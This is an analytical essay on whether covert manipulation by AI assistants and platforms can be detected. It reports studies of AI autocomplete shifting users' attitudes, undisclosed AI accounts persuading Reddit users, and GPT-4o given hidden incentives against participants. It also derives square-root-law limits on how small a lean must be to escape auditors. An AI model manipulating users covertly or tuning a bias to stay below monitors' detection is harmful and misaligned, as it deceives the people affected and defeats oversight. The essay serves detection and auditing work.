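Even with excellent data on what an intervention usually does, it can be impossible to tell what it did on one occasion. *Effects of Causes and Causes of Effects* (Dawid and Musio, 2021) illustrates this with a lawsuit over the drug Lipitor. More than 3,000 women sued its maker, Pfizer, claiming that it had given them diabetes. They had to prove both that Lipitor can cause diabetes, a question about the effects of causes, and that it had caused their own diabetes, a question about the causes of effects. The court was willing to consider the general claim only for the highest dose, 80 milligrams, and found the individual claim unproven in both test cases it examined.

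The same distinction applies to the evidence about X. In an experiment published in *Nature*, researchers randomly assigned 4,965 American users to a ranked or a chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Users who switched to the ranked feed became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans favour, according to Graham's article about the study. This is good evidence of how the ranking affects readers, but it isn't evidence about whether anybody changed the ranking in July 2024.

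Dawid and Musio also separate attribution from what they call backcasting, inferring an uncertain past event from what happened later. A doctor who does not know whether a diabetic patient took Lipitor can use Bayes's theorem to estimate the probability that she did. The 25% probability of an intervention, calculated above, is also a backcast. Once the doctor knows that the patient took the drug, the only question left is whether she would have developed diabetes without it, which nobody can observe.

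The usual starting point for an answer is the fraction of attributable risk. If the outcome has probability p₁ with the intervention and p₀ without it, the fraction is

FAR = 1 − p₀/p₁.

In the running example, suppose Yes has a 30% chance of winning without the lean. With forecast errors of 3 points, that chance implies that forecasters expect Yes to finish about 1.6 points short of half the vote. A 1-point lean reduces the shortfall to about 0.6 points and raises the chance of winning to about 42.4%. In 1,000 such referendums, Yes wins about 424 with the lean and would have won 300 without it, so the lean accounts for 124 of the 424 victories, an attributable fraction of about 29%.

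The conclusion that the lean had a 29% chance of having decided this particular referendum depends on two assumptions. The computer scientist Judea Pearl calls that chance the probability of necessity, which is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the intervention, given that both occurred. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, prove that it equals the attributable fraction under those two assumptions.

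The first assumption is exogeneity, or no confounding, which means that whether somebody intervenes is unrelated to how the vote would have gone without the intervention. An operator who intervenes only when Yes is behind violates it. Suppose the operator intervenes in half of all referendums, and Yes wins 42% of those and 50% of the others. Comparing these rates would suggest that the lean hurts Yes, although the trailing campaigns would have won only 30% of the time without it. Tian and Pearl derive a correction that brings the answer back to 29%. But it requires the win rate that Yes would have had if nobody had ever intervened, here 40%, and records of what actually happened do not contain that figure.

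The other assumption is monotonicity, which here means that the lean never turns a Yes victory into a defeat. This assumption would fail if some voters noticed the lean and punished the Yes side for it. If their reaction turned 100 of the 300 victories Yes would have won anyway into defeats, the lean must have produced 224 of the 424 actual victories, or 53%, even though the win rates would be the same as before. Without monotonicity, 29% is only a lower bound on the share of victories the lean produced, and the upper bound in this example is 100%.

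Courts have often treated a doubled risk as the threshold for legal responsibility. Under exogeneity, a risk ratio above 2 puts the probability of necessity above one half. But the probability may also exceed one half when the ratio is below 2, such as the 1.4 in this example, because the true value may lie far above the lower bound. Larger samples do not close the interval between the bounds. *From Statistical Evidence to Evidence of Causality* (2013) finds that some uncertainty about the probability of causation remains even with the best possible data on the effects of causes.

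The answer also depends on what the counterfactual holds fixed. The 29% holds if the imaginary referendum without the lean has the same scandal, rain and last-minute decisions as the real one. If these chance events were redrawn instead, Yes would lose 70% of the time without the lean, so the probability of necessity would be 70%. Dawid and Musio allow for both kinds of model and say that the choice of what to hold fixed is "a matter of imagination rather than science". When some of the chance events are redrawn, monotonicity has to be weakened to the condition that the intervention never lowers the chance of the outcome. *Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) derives the tightest possible bounds under that condition.

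More detail about the case can narrow the range. If the lean added exactly 1 point and everything else stayed the same, it decided the referendum only if Yes finished less than 1 point above half. Yes would have lost without the lean if it got 50.4% of the vote, but would still have won if it got 53%. The official result gives the margin, but only someone who has measured the lean's effect on voters can compare the two.

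In the example with the 2% prior, most of the doubt is about whether anybody acted. An intervention raises the chance of the break from 5% to 80%, so if there was one, the chance that it caused the break (the attributable fraction) is 94%. Multiplying this by the 25% probability that there was an intervention gives a 23% chance that one caused the break. If the company's instruction to favour Yes had leaked, nobody would doubt that the company had acted, but under the same assumptions the chance that its action changed who won would be only 29%.

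## How small must an intervention be to leave no usable trace?

Detecting a 1-point lean from election results takes dozens of elections. An analyst may need only a few hundred of the assistant's answers to detect the lean in them, because answers are easy to collect and the analyst can often find out how the assistant behaves when nobody has adjusted it.

An adjustment to an AI system can leave several kinds of trace:

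- Wording: an answer may contain a slanted phrase or repeat part of a hidden instruction. A single answer can be enough if nothing else would have produced it.
- Statistical drift: no one answer looks odd, but over thousands of them the Yes arguments come first more often than they used to, or run a few words longer.
- Logs: the company's systems may record who changed what and when, along with the conversations that followed.
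- Code and configuration: an adjustment made inside the company changes a file, such as the model itself, its standing instructions or the rules for ranking sources. Anyone who holds the versions from before and after can compare them.
- Coordination in time: answers in several languages shift on the same day, or rival assistants start repeating the same claim within hours of each other.

For most of these traces, a baseline is easier to establish than it is for a vote. An analyst can ask an assistant the same question ten thousand times in a week, and if each question opens a new conversation, the answers are nearly independent, unlike votes. The company can run the old version beside the new one on the same questions, which gives it a counterfactual that nobody has for an election. A configuration file has no ordinary variation, since it either matches the approved version or doesn't.

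Assistants also change for innocent reasons, such as a company update or new stories on the web. The right baseline is the same assistant's earlier answers, which may not have been even-handed.

Making a lean weaker does not affect every trace equally. It reduces the statistical evidence in each answer, but the log entry that records the adjustment stays exactly as it was. The limits below therefore apply only to a watcher who has to rely on the outputs. (Who can see the logs is a separate matter.)

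### The square-root law

Researchers first worked out these limits for steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside an innocent-looking object, or cover, such as a photograph. Ker found in *Batch Steganography and Pooled Steganalysis* that when a watcher pools weak evidence from many covers, the amount a sender can hide securely grows only as the square root of the number of covers.

Ker (2010), in *Capacity of (Imperfect) Stegosystems*, gives a simplified version with a short proof. The cover consists of n independent black or white pixels, and the message changes the odds of white in m of them. The watcher counts the white pixels. Suppose there are a million pixels, half of them white on average, and a pixel used by the message is white 60% of the time. The count ordinarily varies by about 500. A message that uses 100,000 pixels adds 10,000 to the count on average, far more than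 that, while one that uses 1,000 pixels adds only 100, well within that variation. If m grows faster than √n, the watcher's error rate approaches zero as n grows. If m grows more slowly than √n, every possible detector ends up close to guessing.

*Limits of Reliable Communication with Low Probability of Detection on AWGN Channels* (Bash, Goeckel and Towsley, 2012) proves a similar law for radio, where the sender hides a signal in background noise. The steps in its proof can be used to calculate how far an assistant can slant its responses without detection.

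Each answer gets a score for how strongly it favours Yes, measured in standard deviations of the score's ordinary variation. Honest answers score zero on average, and the adjustment adds δ to each score. The watcher raises false alarms at rate α and misses the adjustment at rate β. Blind guessing gives α + β = 1, so 1 − α − β measures the watcher's advantage over guessing.

1. For the best possible test, the advantage equals the total variation distance between the data with and without the lean. This is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any one event.
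2. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits this distance to at most √(KL/2).
3. With scores measured in standard deviations, n independent answers have a KL divergence of nδ²/2.
4. The watcher's advantage is therefore at most δ√n/2.

To keep the advantage at or below 0.1, it is enough to have

δ ≤ 0.2/√n, which makes the total nδ ≤ 0.2√n.

Across a million messages, the largest undetectable total lean is 200 units, where one unit is a lean of one standard deviation in one message. Across a hundred million messages, it is 2,000 units. The total grows only tenfold when the number of messages grows a hundredfold, so the lean in each message must fall from 0.0002 to 0.00002 standard deviations to stay undetectable.

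Pinsker's inequality slightly overstates the watcher's advantage. The exact advantage at this limit is 0.08, and an advantage of 0.1 would allow about 251 units in a million messages. Either way, the evidence is nearly useless. At the limit, a test with a 5% false alarm rate would detect the lean 7.4% of the time. An investigator who thought an intervention 2% likely would think it about 3% likely after an alarm.

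A constant lean soon becomes obvious as answers accumulate. If every answer leans by 0.01 standard deviations, the leans in a million answers add up to 10,000 standard deviations, while the total ordinarily varies by 1,000. For a lean of 0.10, as large as the memory effect in the American audit, about 620 answers give an 80% chance of detection under the earlier sample-size rule.

Suppose each of the assistant's two million users gets one answer, a lean of 0.10 standard deviations in every answer produces the 60,000 extra Yes votes, and weaker leans produce proportionally fewer. If the watcher sees every answer and knows the baseline exactly, the largest undetectable lean is about 0.00014 standard deviations, which by this rough conversion would produce about 85 extra Yes votes.

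However, few watchers see every answer. In the formula, n counts only the answers the watcher examines, but the lean affects every answer the assistant gives. A watcher who samples 1,000 answers could miss a lean of 0.0063, or about 3,800 votes. If the sample stays at 1,000 while the number of users grows, the number of votes that can be shifted undetected grows in proportion to the number of users rather than to its square root.

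### Why hidden messages differ from a lean

In the radio problem, the signal's average power must shrink as 1/√n. Power is the square of strength, so the strength shrinks only as 1/n^(1/4). With a million transmissions and the same limit of 0.1, the signal can have a strength of about 0.017 standard deviations, over 80 times the lean allowed above. It can be this strong because it goes up and down in a pattern that looks random to the watcher. The intended receiver can read the pattern using a secret shared with the sender.

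Voters share no such secret, and pushes in opposite directions would cancel out in the result. Someone who wants more Yes votes has to push the answers in one direction on average, and the watcher can detect that by averaging them.

Bash and colleagues show that a sender who knows a minimum level for the watcher's noise can covertly send a number of bits proportional to √n. Without that knowledge, the number has to grow more slowly than √n. The sender can hide nothing from a watcher with no noise, such as one who compares two versions of a configuration file.

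Hiding the time of a transmission can help the sender. *Hiding Information in Noise* (2015) points out that a watcher who doesn't know when a message may come has to monitor for much longer than the transmission lasts. The covert adversary that Ramtin and colleagues describe also starts at an unknown time, but is still subject to a square-root limit, with the time between false alarms replacing the number of messages. Both results depend on the KL divergence being proportional to the square of the change when the change is small.

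### When the watcher's baseline is uncertain

So far the watcher has known exactly how honest answers behave. Suppose instead that the watcher's estimate of the honest average has an error with standard deviation τ. The average of n answers then differs from the estimate for two reasons. Chance variation contributes a variance of 1/n, which shrinks as answers accumulate, and the error in the baseline contributes τ², which does not. The limit becomes

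δ ≤ 0.2 × √(τ² + 1/n).

Even a small τ makes a great difference when there are many messages:

| Messages examined | Undetectable total, baseline known exactly | Undetectable total, τ = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 20 | 28 |
| 1 million | 200 | about 2,000 |
| 100 million | 2,000 | about 200,000 |

Once n is well above 1/τ² (10,000 here), collecting more messages barely improves detection. The undetectable lean per message stays near 0.002 standard deviations, so the undetectable total grows in proportion to n.

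A τ of 0.01 is the error that remains after estimating the baseline from 10,000 honest answers. A watcher can reduce it by collecting more honest answers. If the watcher collects as many honest answers as suspect ones, the square-root law applies again, with limits about 41% higher than if the baseline were known exactly. But if the uncertainty comes from updates that shift the assistant's average by 0.01 in unpredictable directions, a larger sample from either period will not remove it. The watcher would have to run the old and new versions side by side or find out what each update changed.

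In the referendum example, a τ of 0.01 raises the undetectable effect from 85 votes to about 1,200, even if the watcher sees all two million answers. The operator could hide the whole 60,000-vote lean equally well only if the watcher's baseline were uncertain by half a standard deviation. That would be a very poor baseline for an assistant anyone can question. The baseline for the referendum itself is worse, since forecasts miss by 3 points, five times the effect of the lean.

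The same thing happens in radio. *Hiding Information in Noise* explains that if the noise level fluctuates at random, the sender can transmit an amount proportional to n, because the watcher has no constant baseline for comparison. This holds even if the watcher knows the highest and lowest levels the noise can reach. *On Covert Communication with Noise Uncertainty* (2016) notes that the size of the benefit depends on how one models the uncertainty. Earlier work had assumed that the noise always took the value least favourable to the watcher. Accounting for how likely each noise level is gives significantly different results.

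The square-root law can also fail when the watcher knows the baseline perfectly. In *Fundamental Limits of Communication with Low Probability of Detection*, Wang, Wornell and Zheng (2015) prove the law for a broad class of channels, provided that the baseline, which is what the watcher sees when the sender is silent, is not a mixture of the outputs the sender's signals would produce. Fair coin tosses violate this condition because they are an equal mixture of heads and tails. If the watcher expects fair tosses, a sender can choose heads or tails to spell out an encrypted message, and the string still looks like fair tosses. Each toss can carry one bit, so the length of the hidden message can grow in proportion to n. According to *From Classical to Quantum Channels* (2026), uncertainty about the channel can have a similar effect, because averaging over the possible channels can turn the watcher's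 baseline into such a mixture.

Ker calls a system perfect if its altered objects follow exactly the same distribution as the covers. He doubts anyone could know that a real system is perfect, because statistical models of real covers are "(very) inaccurate". *The square root law of steganographic capacity for Markov covers* also notes that in practice neither the sender nor the watcher knows the cover source perfectly. *Reliable Deniable Communication* (2013) attributes the disagreement between square-root and proportional results largely to different ideas of what a realistic system is.

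Output that is statistically identical to normal output can hide a message, but it can't hide a bias in anything the watcher measures, because the bias would change the statistics. For example, if a coin is biased toward heads, a watcher who counts heads will eventually notice. A bias goes undetected only if it affects something the watcher doesn't measure. An auditor who records only which side of an issue an assistant presents first could collect a million answers without learning which side gets the more persuasive arguments.

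### Knowing that some messages were altered, but not which

Suppose an operator alters only 63 answers in a million, shifting each by 2.35 standard deviations. The shifts add 148 units to a total that ordinarily varies by 1,000, which is too little to notice. The altered answers don't stand out individually either, because about 9,400 honest answers score above 2.35 by chance, and the highest honest score in a million is usually close to 5.

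Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, study this kind of problem. One of their examples is a covert radio signal that slightly raises the power at a few unknown frequencies. They write the altered share of n observations as n^(−β) and the size of each alteration as √(2r ln n), where β measures how rare the alterations are and r how strong. As n grows, a test can separate altered data from clean data almost without error if r exceeds a certain boundary, and no test works if r falls below it. For β between ½ and ¾, the boundary is

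r = β − ½.

Sixty-three answers in a million correspond to β = 0.7, so the boundary is r = 0.2. At that boundary, the size of the alteration is √(2 × 0.2 × 13.8), or about 2.35 standard deviations.

Identifying which answers were altered requires a much larger alteration than detecting that some were. The investigator needs a cutoff high enough that fewer honest answers than altered ones lie above it. Ignoring factors that change slowly with n, about n^(1−r) honest answers exceed √(2r ln n), and n^(1−β) answers are altered. So r must exceed β, which here means an alteration of about 4.4 standard deviations. With a cutoff at that level, the investigator would expect to catch half of the 63 altered answers, along with five or six honest ones. Between 2.35 and 4.4 standard deviations, an investigator can in theory establish that somebody tampered with the answers but cannot produce a reliable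 list of the altered ones.

Donoho and Jin recommend a test called higher criticism, which builds on an idea of John Tukey's. Tukey described a young psychologist who was proud that 11 of 250 tests were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone should produce 12.5. Higher criticism makes this comparison at many significance levels and uses the largest excess, measured in standard deviations. It works everywhere above the boundary, even if the analyst does not know in advance how many observations were altered or by how much.

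In a simulation repeated 100 times, Donoho and Jin drew a million values and replaced 1,000 of them with values shifted by about 2.04 standard deviations. Based on the normal distribution, a clean set should contain about 23 values above 4.07, twice the shift, and an altered set about 44. That excess is more than four times the ordinary variation, so the alteration is easy to detect. However, about half of the 44 values are unaltered, and about 980 of the altered values fall below 4.07.

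The boundary describes what happens as n grows without limit, and Donoho and Jin warn that tests may need enormous samples to succeed near it. A million answers are too few in the example with 63 altered answers. If the analyst counts the answers above 4.5 and reports tampering when there are eight or more, the false alarm rate is about 2%, because a million unaltered answers contain an average of 3.4 above that threshold. Altering 63 answers by 2.35 raises the average only to 4.4, so the analyst will usually miss the tampering. Altering them by 3.3 raises it to about 10.7, and the analyst detects the tampering about 83% of the time. Even then, the answers above 4.5 would include only about seven of the 63, mixed with three or four unaltered ones.

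These tests also need a very accurate baseline for rare answers. If honest answers scored above 4.5 ten times in a million instead of 3.4 times, because their scores did not quite follow the normal distribution, the same rule would flag most clean samples. An analyst can estimate the average score from a few thousand honest answers, but would need millions to measure how often scores this rare occur.

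## Do people notice when an AI system is influencing them?

An auditor who compares thousands of answers can detect a bias too slight to see in any one of them. A user reads only a few answers and rarely knows what the assistant would have written without the bias. In the experiments where researchers asked participants about it, most had noticed neither the bias nor its effect on them.

The best evidence comes from experiments on autocomplete, which suggests how to finish a sentence as someone types it. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2026) reports two preregistered experiments with a total of 2,582 people. Participants' reported attitudes moved towards the AI's position, and most participants were unaware that the suggestions were biased or had influenced them.

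In the first experiment in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026), 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardised testing in education. One group wrote unaided. Another received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, which the researchers had set up to favour testing, and could accept them by pressing the tab key. The third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments and then wrote without autocomplete. Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion of testing on a five-point scale. This question was mixed with others on different subjects to disguise the purpose of the study.

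The autocomplete group ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than the group that wrote unaided. Reading the arguments as a list had a weaker effect, so part of the shift must have come from writing with the tool. About 30% of the people who received suggestions accepted none of them, and their attitudes shifted too. That finding is less certain than the others because these people chose to reject the suggestions and may have differed from the unaided writers from the start.

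In the second experiment, researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before the writing task. Each person then wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. GPT-4 gave some of them suggestions that leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. People who saw the suggestions moved from their earlier answers towards the AI's position, while those who wrote unaided did not.

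The researchers warned some participants about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. They expected this to help, because similar warnings have worked against misinformation, but neither reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, says in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. Knowing that a tool is biased evidently does not tell people how much it has influenced them, or how to correct for it.

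Roughly three-quarters of the participants with AI support called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Interpreting this figure requires knowing how many people would say the same of an even-handed assistant. If three-quarters would, the ratings contain no evidence of bias. If 95% would, someone with enough ratings could detect the bias even though most individual users missed it. In the referendum example, if only a tenth of the two million users found the answers unbalanced, that would still be 200,000 people, but honest assistants attract such complaints too.

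The result agrees with an earlier experiment by Maurice Jakesch, who asked more than 1,500 people to write about whether social media is good for society. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that those with a biased assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph agreeing with it as those who wrote without AI. Naaman told Science News that changing 20,000 minds in Pennsylvania could flip an election, but neither study measured votes, and nobody knows how many votes a half-point shift on an attitude scale would change.

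### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters can award a "delta" to commenters who change or seriously challenge their view. Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers covertly used AI accounts to join these discussions. They posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' extended abstract, cites experts' warnings that malicious actors could use such systems to manipulate public opinion.

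Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, describe how the accounts worked. For each post, the system generated sixteen possible replies, a language model judged them in a tournament, and an account posted the winner after a random delay. The experiment had three conditions:

- generic replies
- replies tailored to the poster's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which other language models had inferred from past posts
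- replies from a model trained further on comments that had earned deltas

Unlike most of the autocomplete users, a forum member who awarded a delta knew that a comment had affected their opinion, but not that a machine had written it. The moderators found out when the researchers contacted them on 17 March 2025, after the experiment had ended, and they told the members on 26 April. Some readers may have been suspicious before then, but the experiment ran for four months without being exposed. Reddit banned the accounts. The university stood by its approval of the research but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

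The publicly reported totals range from 6 to 12 deltas per account. Those totals alone do not show how persuasive the AI was, because good comments by people earn deltas too. Testing whether personal tailoring helped, for instance, requires comparing the success of tailored and generic replies. Reddit allowed the moderators to release an archive of the comments, but the archive does not identify the condition or the model behind each one, so outsiders cannot repeat that comparison.

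Jaidka and Ahmed used a language model to label the 1,532 comments in the archive, which came from 33 accounts, and checked samples of the labels by hand. About 67% of the comments mentioned the identity of the person they addressed or claimed an identity for the writer, such as trauma counsellor or immigrant. About 75% appealed to outside sources such as laws and research, and 65% to first-hand experience, which a language model does not have. About 93% disagreed with the poster or corrected them, though many also conceded a point. Earlier research on the same forum found that most counter-arguments written by people make no claim to authority.

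The accounts left a strong statistical trace as a group, but Jaidka and Ahmed had to know which accounts to examine together to find it. Before the disclosure, an investigator would have had to pick them out from all the human members, and a single comment that mentions a study and a personal anecdote looks unremarkable. The comparison with people is also indirect, since it relies on earlier studies instead of human comments from the same threads. The analysis covers how the AI argued, but not whether its arguments changed anyone's mind.

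### Manipulative text and changed beliefs

A text can change a reader's mind without looking manipulative, and manipulative tactics can fail to persuade anyone. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, therefore measures the use of these tactics separately from their effect. "Propensity" is how often the model uses manipulative cues, and "efficacy" is how far people's beliefs or behaviour change compared with a control group. In one condition, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use particular manipulative cues. In another, they gave it only the goal.

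Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, tested whether one predicts the other. Their dataset, PUPPET, contains conversations between GPT-4o and 1,035 people in the United States and Britain. Each participant:

1. chose an everyday question, such as whether to start investing;
2. rated a related statement from 0 to 100, for example that investing more money is generally beneficial even at high risk;
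3. exchanged five to ten rounds of messages with GPT-4o;
4. rated the statement again.

In some conversations, GPT-4o had a hidden incentive that could harm the participant, such as selling them something or making them dependent on it. In others, it had a hidden aim of supporting the participant's wellbeing, or no hidden aim. Some versions also used a profile of the participant. The researchers revealed the incentives at the end, and their main results concern how far beliefs moved, not whether anyone had become suspicious.

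The researchers then had GPT-4o score all the conversations using four published methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, which produced nine scores. One of these, an overall rating of persuasiveness, correlated at 0.137 with the size of the belief change, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The other eight correlations lay between −0.05 and 0.04, within the range expected by chance in a sample of this size. Finding manipulative tactics in a transcript therefore gave almost no indication of how far the participant's belief had moved.

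This result has two weaknesses. People seldom give the same rating twice, so the measured change includes some random variation, which weakens any correlation. GPT-4o also did all the scoring, and another judge might have done it better. Shen and colleagues argue that recognising manipulative language, which is the methods' intended task, differs from predicting belief change. They do not claim that the methods fail at the intended task.

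Language models did somewhat better when the researchers asked them directly to predict the change in rating. Given the transcript and the first rating, four models made predictions that correlated with the actual changes at between 0.38 and 0.46. The best model still had a typical error of 20 points. The actual changes had a standard deviation of about 22, so predicting the average change for everybody, without reading the transcripts, would have done only slightly worse. Part of the models' success may come from the first rating, because someone who starts at 95 has much more room to fall than to rise.

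An auditor could therefore prove that the leaning assistant's answers favour Yes and still have no good estimate of how many votes it changed. Anna Gausen of the UK's AI Security Institute argues for randomised trials on similar grounds. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen points out that automated tests can find persuasive arguments in a model's output, but the effect of those arguments depends on who reads them, what that person already believed and how long the exposure lasts.

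### Small edits to other people's posts

An AI system can also influence opinion by editing what people write to each other. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) studied this in two parts in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, but only the first part measures the behaviour of real AI systems. In that part, they asked nine language models to improve posts or turn arguments into posts on 13 contested topics, and told them to preserve the original voice and meaning. Software scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour). The bias of an edit is the new version's score minus the original's.

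The edits tended to shift posts on a given topic in one direction. Google's Gemma 3, for example, moved posts towards "in favour" on feminism and most other topics, and towards "against" on atheism. Tsirtsis and colleagues left out edits that reversed a post's stance, since an author would probably reject those, so reversals do not explain the shift. Making every post more emphatic cannot easily explain it either, because that would push posts for and against in opposite directions, and the changes would largely cancel out in the average.

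Models from different companies drifted in similar directions, like the assistants in the Spanish audit. The drift correlated only moderately (0.41) with the opinions the models gave when asked directly. On atheism, their answers were favourable but their edits were unfavourable, so an auditor who only asked for their opinions would have got the direction of the lean wrong.

No people took part in this experiment, so it does not show whether authors would notice. An author can compare the edit with the draft, but readers see only the edited post. The researchers had both versions of hundreds of posts, so they could average out the differences between individual edits.

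The second part of the study is a simulation. It assumes that a person's opinion in each round is

λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of the opinions in neighbours' posts,

where λ is the person's stubbornness, and the AI has edited the posts. Edited posts move their readers slightly. The readers then write slightly different posts, which the AI edits again. In the simplest version, everybody is equally stubborn, no one has more influence overall than anyone else, and each edit moves an opinion by a fraction s of the distance to a fixed point. The average opinion finally shifts by

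(1 − λ) / (λ + (1 − λ)s)

times the bias of a single round of edits. With s = 0.1 and λ = 0.3, the factor is 1.9, so the network nearly doubles the bias. With λ = 0.6 it is 0.6, and people's stubbornness dampens the bias instead.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also ran the simulation on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users. They modelled the edits on Gemma's and had the AI edit every post by 60% of users. The average opinion on abortion shifted by up to 8.9 times the bias of a single round. In the simple formula, a factor that large would require a λ of about 0.1 or less, meaning that people gave their own original opinion hardly any weight. The drift in the edited posts was measured, but the 8.9 depends on assumptions about how people respond to what they read. The headline of a summary by Wachter, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2026), *AI-powered social media can subtly manipulate opinion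 at scale, new study finds*, leaves out this distinction.

The researchers could trace one bias to its cause because X had published the instructions behind its "Explain this post" button, which asks the company's AI system, Grok, for background on a post. The researchers used these instructions to have Grok explain 39 pro-choice and 39 pro-life posts, five times each. Grok's explanations supported the post's own position about 24 percentage points more often when the post was pro-life. The researchers then repeated the test four times, leaving out a different guideline each time. They found no significant bias when they left out the guideline about challenging mainstream narratives. This identifies what caused the bias in the text, but it does not show that X intended a bias on abortion or measure what readers came to believe.

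### Switching a feed on and off

The field experiment on X did measure opinions, in 4,965 users who spent seven weeks with either a ranked or a chronological feed. In *The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) report that the ranking promoted conservative content and demoted posts by traditional media. According to Graham, in addition to the change in policy priorities, the share of users with a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, fell by 7.4 percentage points among those who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed. The researchers detected no effect on which party people identified with.

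Users can see which feed they have switched on, but its political lean is harder to notice. Graham reports that the ranking raised the share of right-leaning content by 2.9 percentage points, or about three posts in every hundred. Someone who scrolls through only one feed can't compare it with what another would have shown them that week.

Users who switched the other way, from the ranked feed to the chronological one, hardly changed their views, Nature Asia reports. Gauthier and colleagues propose that the ranking leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then keep appearing in the chronological feed. A user who suspects the ranking of influencing them might therefore turn it off for a few weeks, notice no change in their opinions and wrongly conclude that it never had any effect. An outside analyst who waited for opinions to return to their old level would make the same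 mistake.

### What only the experimenter could compare

When researchers ask someone whether an AI system influenced them, they are asking that person to judge cause and effect in a single case. Neither the person nor the researchers can observe what that person would have thought or done without the system's influence, but the researchers know who was assigned to each group and can compare group averages.

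An experiment can detect the effect of a covert intervention with fairly small groups. Assuming that opinions on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1.2, an experiment with about 90 people per group has an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift in either direction, at a 5% false alarm rate. A person whose own opinion moves by half a point cannot distinguish this from an ordinary change of mind. The Reddit archive lacks the list of conditions, and outsiders who studied the 2024 break in engagement on X had no random assignment.

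The number of people who notice is less certain than the size of these shifts. Participants may not want to admit that software influenced them, or may not have thought about it until a researcher asked. People's feelings about a system also don't reliably show how it affects them. In a month-long trial that Gausen describes, 3,500 people talked to AI systems that the researchers had made more or less inclined to seek a relationship. Participants wanted to spend more time with the AI even as they enjoyed it less.

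The autocomplete and PUPPET experiments also don't show how long the changes last, because they measured beliefs immediately after a single session. Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the autocomplete experiments could not separate three explanations. Participants may have adjusted their stated attitude to match what they had just written, inferred their real attitude from it, or had the biased arguments fresh in mind. If the last explanation is right, much of the half-point shift might fade within days, although an assistant that people use every day would keep renewing it.

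## What happened in cases where only the trace or only the effect was found?

In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at its uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, far more than usually broke in that time. The losses showed up, without explanation, in the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that inspects the plant. A likely cause emerged in 2010, when an antivirus company found Stuxnet, malicious software that changes the speed of certain industrial motors.

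A gas centrifuge enriches uranium by spinning uranium hexafluoride gas so fast that the heavier atoms collect near the wall. Natanz used the IR-1, an old design that broke often. The plant linked these machines in cascades of 164, and 18 cascades made up a module. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, used the IAEA's counts to follow each module. The worst damage was in the one called A26:

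| Date | Cascades enriching | Under vacuum, without uranium | Disconnected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 August 2009 | 10 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 November 2009 | 6 | 12 | 0 |
| 31 January 2010 | 6 | 1 | 11 |
| 24 May 2010 | 6 | 7 | 5 |

Officials close to the IAEA put ordinary breakage at up to 10% a year. Centrifuges usually spin both when enriching and when under vacuum, so about 5,900 were spinning across the plant in early November. At 10% a year, about 150 of them would have broken in the next three months, which leaves some 850 to explain. Chance is a poor explanation for the rest. It is somewhat more plausible than it would be if centrifuges failed independently, because the shock wave from one crash can destroy neighbouring centrifuges.

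The plant's output of enriched uranium, however, rose significantly in the same three months and stayed at the higher level, though still far below what the machines were designed to achieve. If the saboteurs wanted to reduce Iran's stock of enriched uranium, production was the outcome that mattered most to them, and anyone watching it alone would have seen no sign of an attack.

Before considering sabotage, Albright and colleagues looked at ordinary causes. Iran might have made or assembled the centrifuges in A26 badly. But A24, the module it installed first, had run relatively well, and bad parts would not explain why the machines in A26 took so long to fail. A24 might have run better because its centrifuges came from the smuggling network of the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan, which would make A26 the first module built from Iranian parts. That would have required about 2,500 more imported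 machines than Iran and Pakistan had acknowledged, and there was no evidence of their delivery.

### What Stuxnet's code revealed

Two motor speeds in Stuxnet's code point to the IR-1. One routine returns motors to 1,064 turns per second, which a government official had told the researchers in 2008 was the IR-1's nominal speed. Another raises them to 1,410. At that speed, the wall of an IR-1 rotor moves at 443 metres per second, and its aluminium can withstand about 440 to 450. The code speeds the motors up for 15 minutes, waits about 27 days, slows them almost to a stop over 50 minutes, returns them to normal and waits again. It also switches off warnings to the operators.

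These details are strong evidence of what somebody intended but weaker evidence of what happened in A26. Before it attacks, Stuxnet checks for two makes of frequency converter, the device that sets a motor's speed. Albright and colleagues could not confirm that Natanz had them. Fifteen minutes may also be too short for the motors to reach 1,410 turns per second. From the nominal speed, they would get to about 1,381, which might or might not break the rotor. Safety systems that Stuxnet did not control could have saved some of the machines. The researchers called Stuxnet "a reasonable explanation" for the damage and said questions remained.

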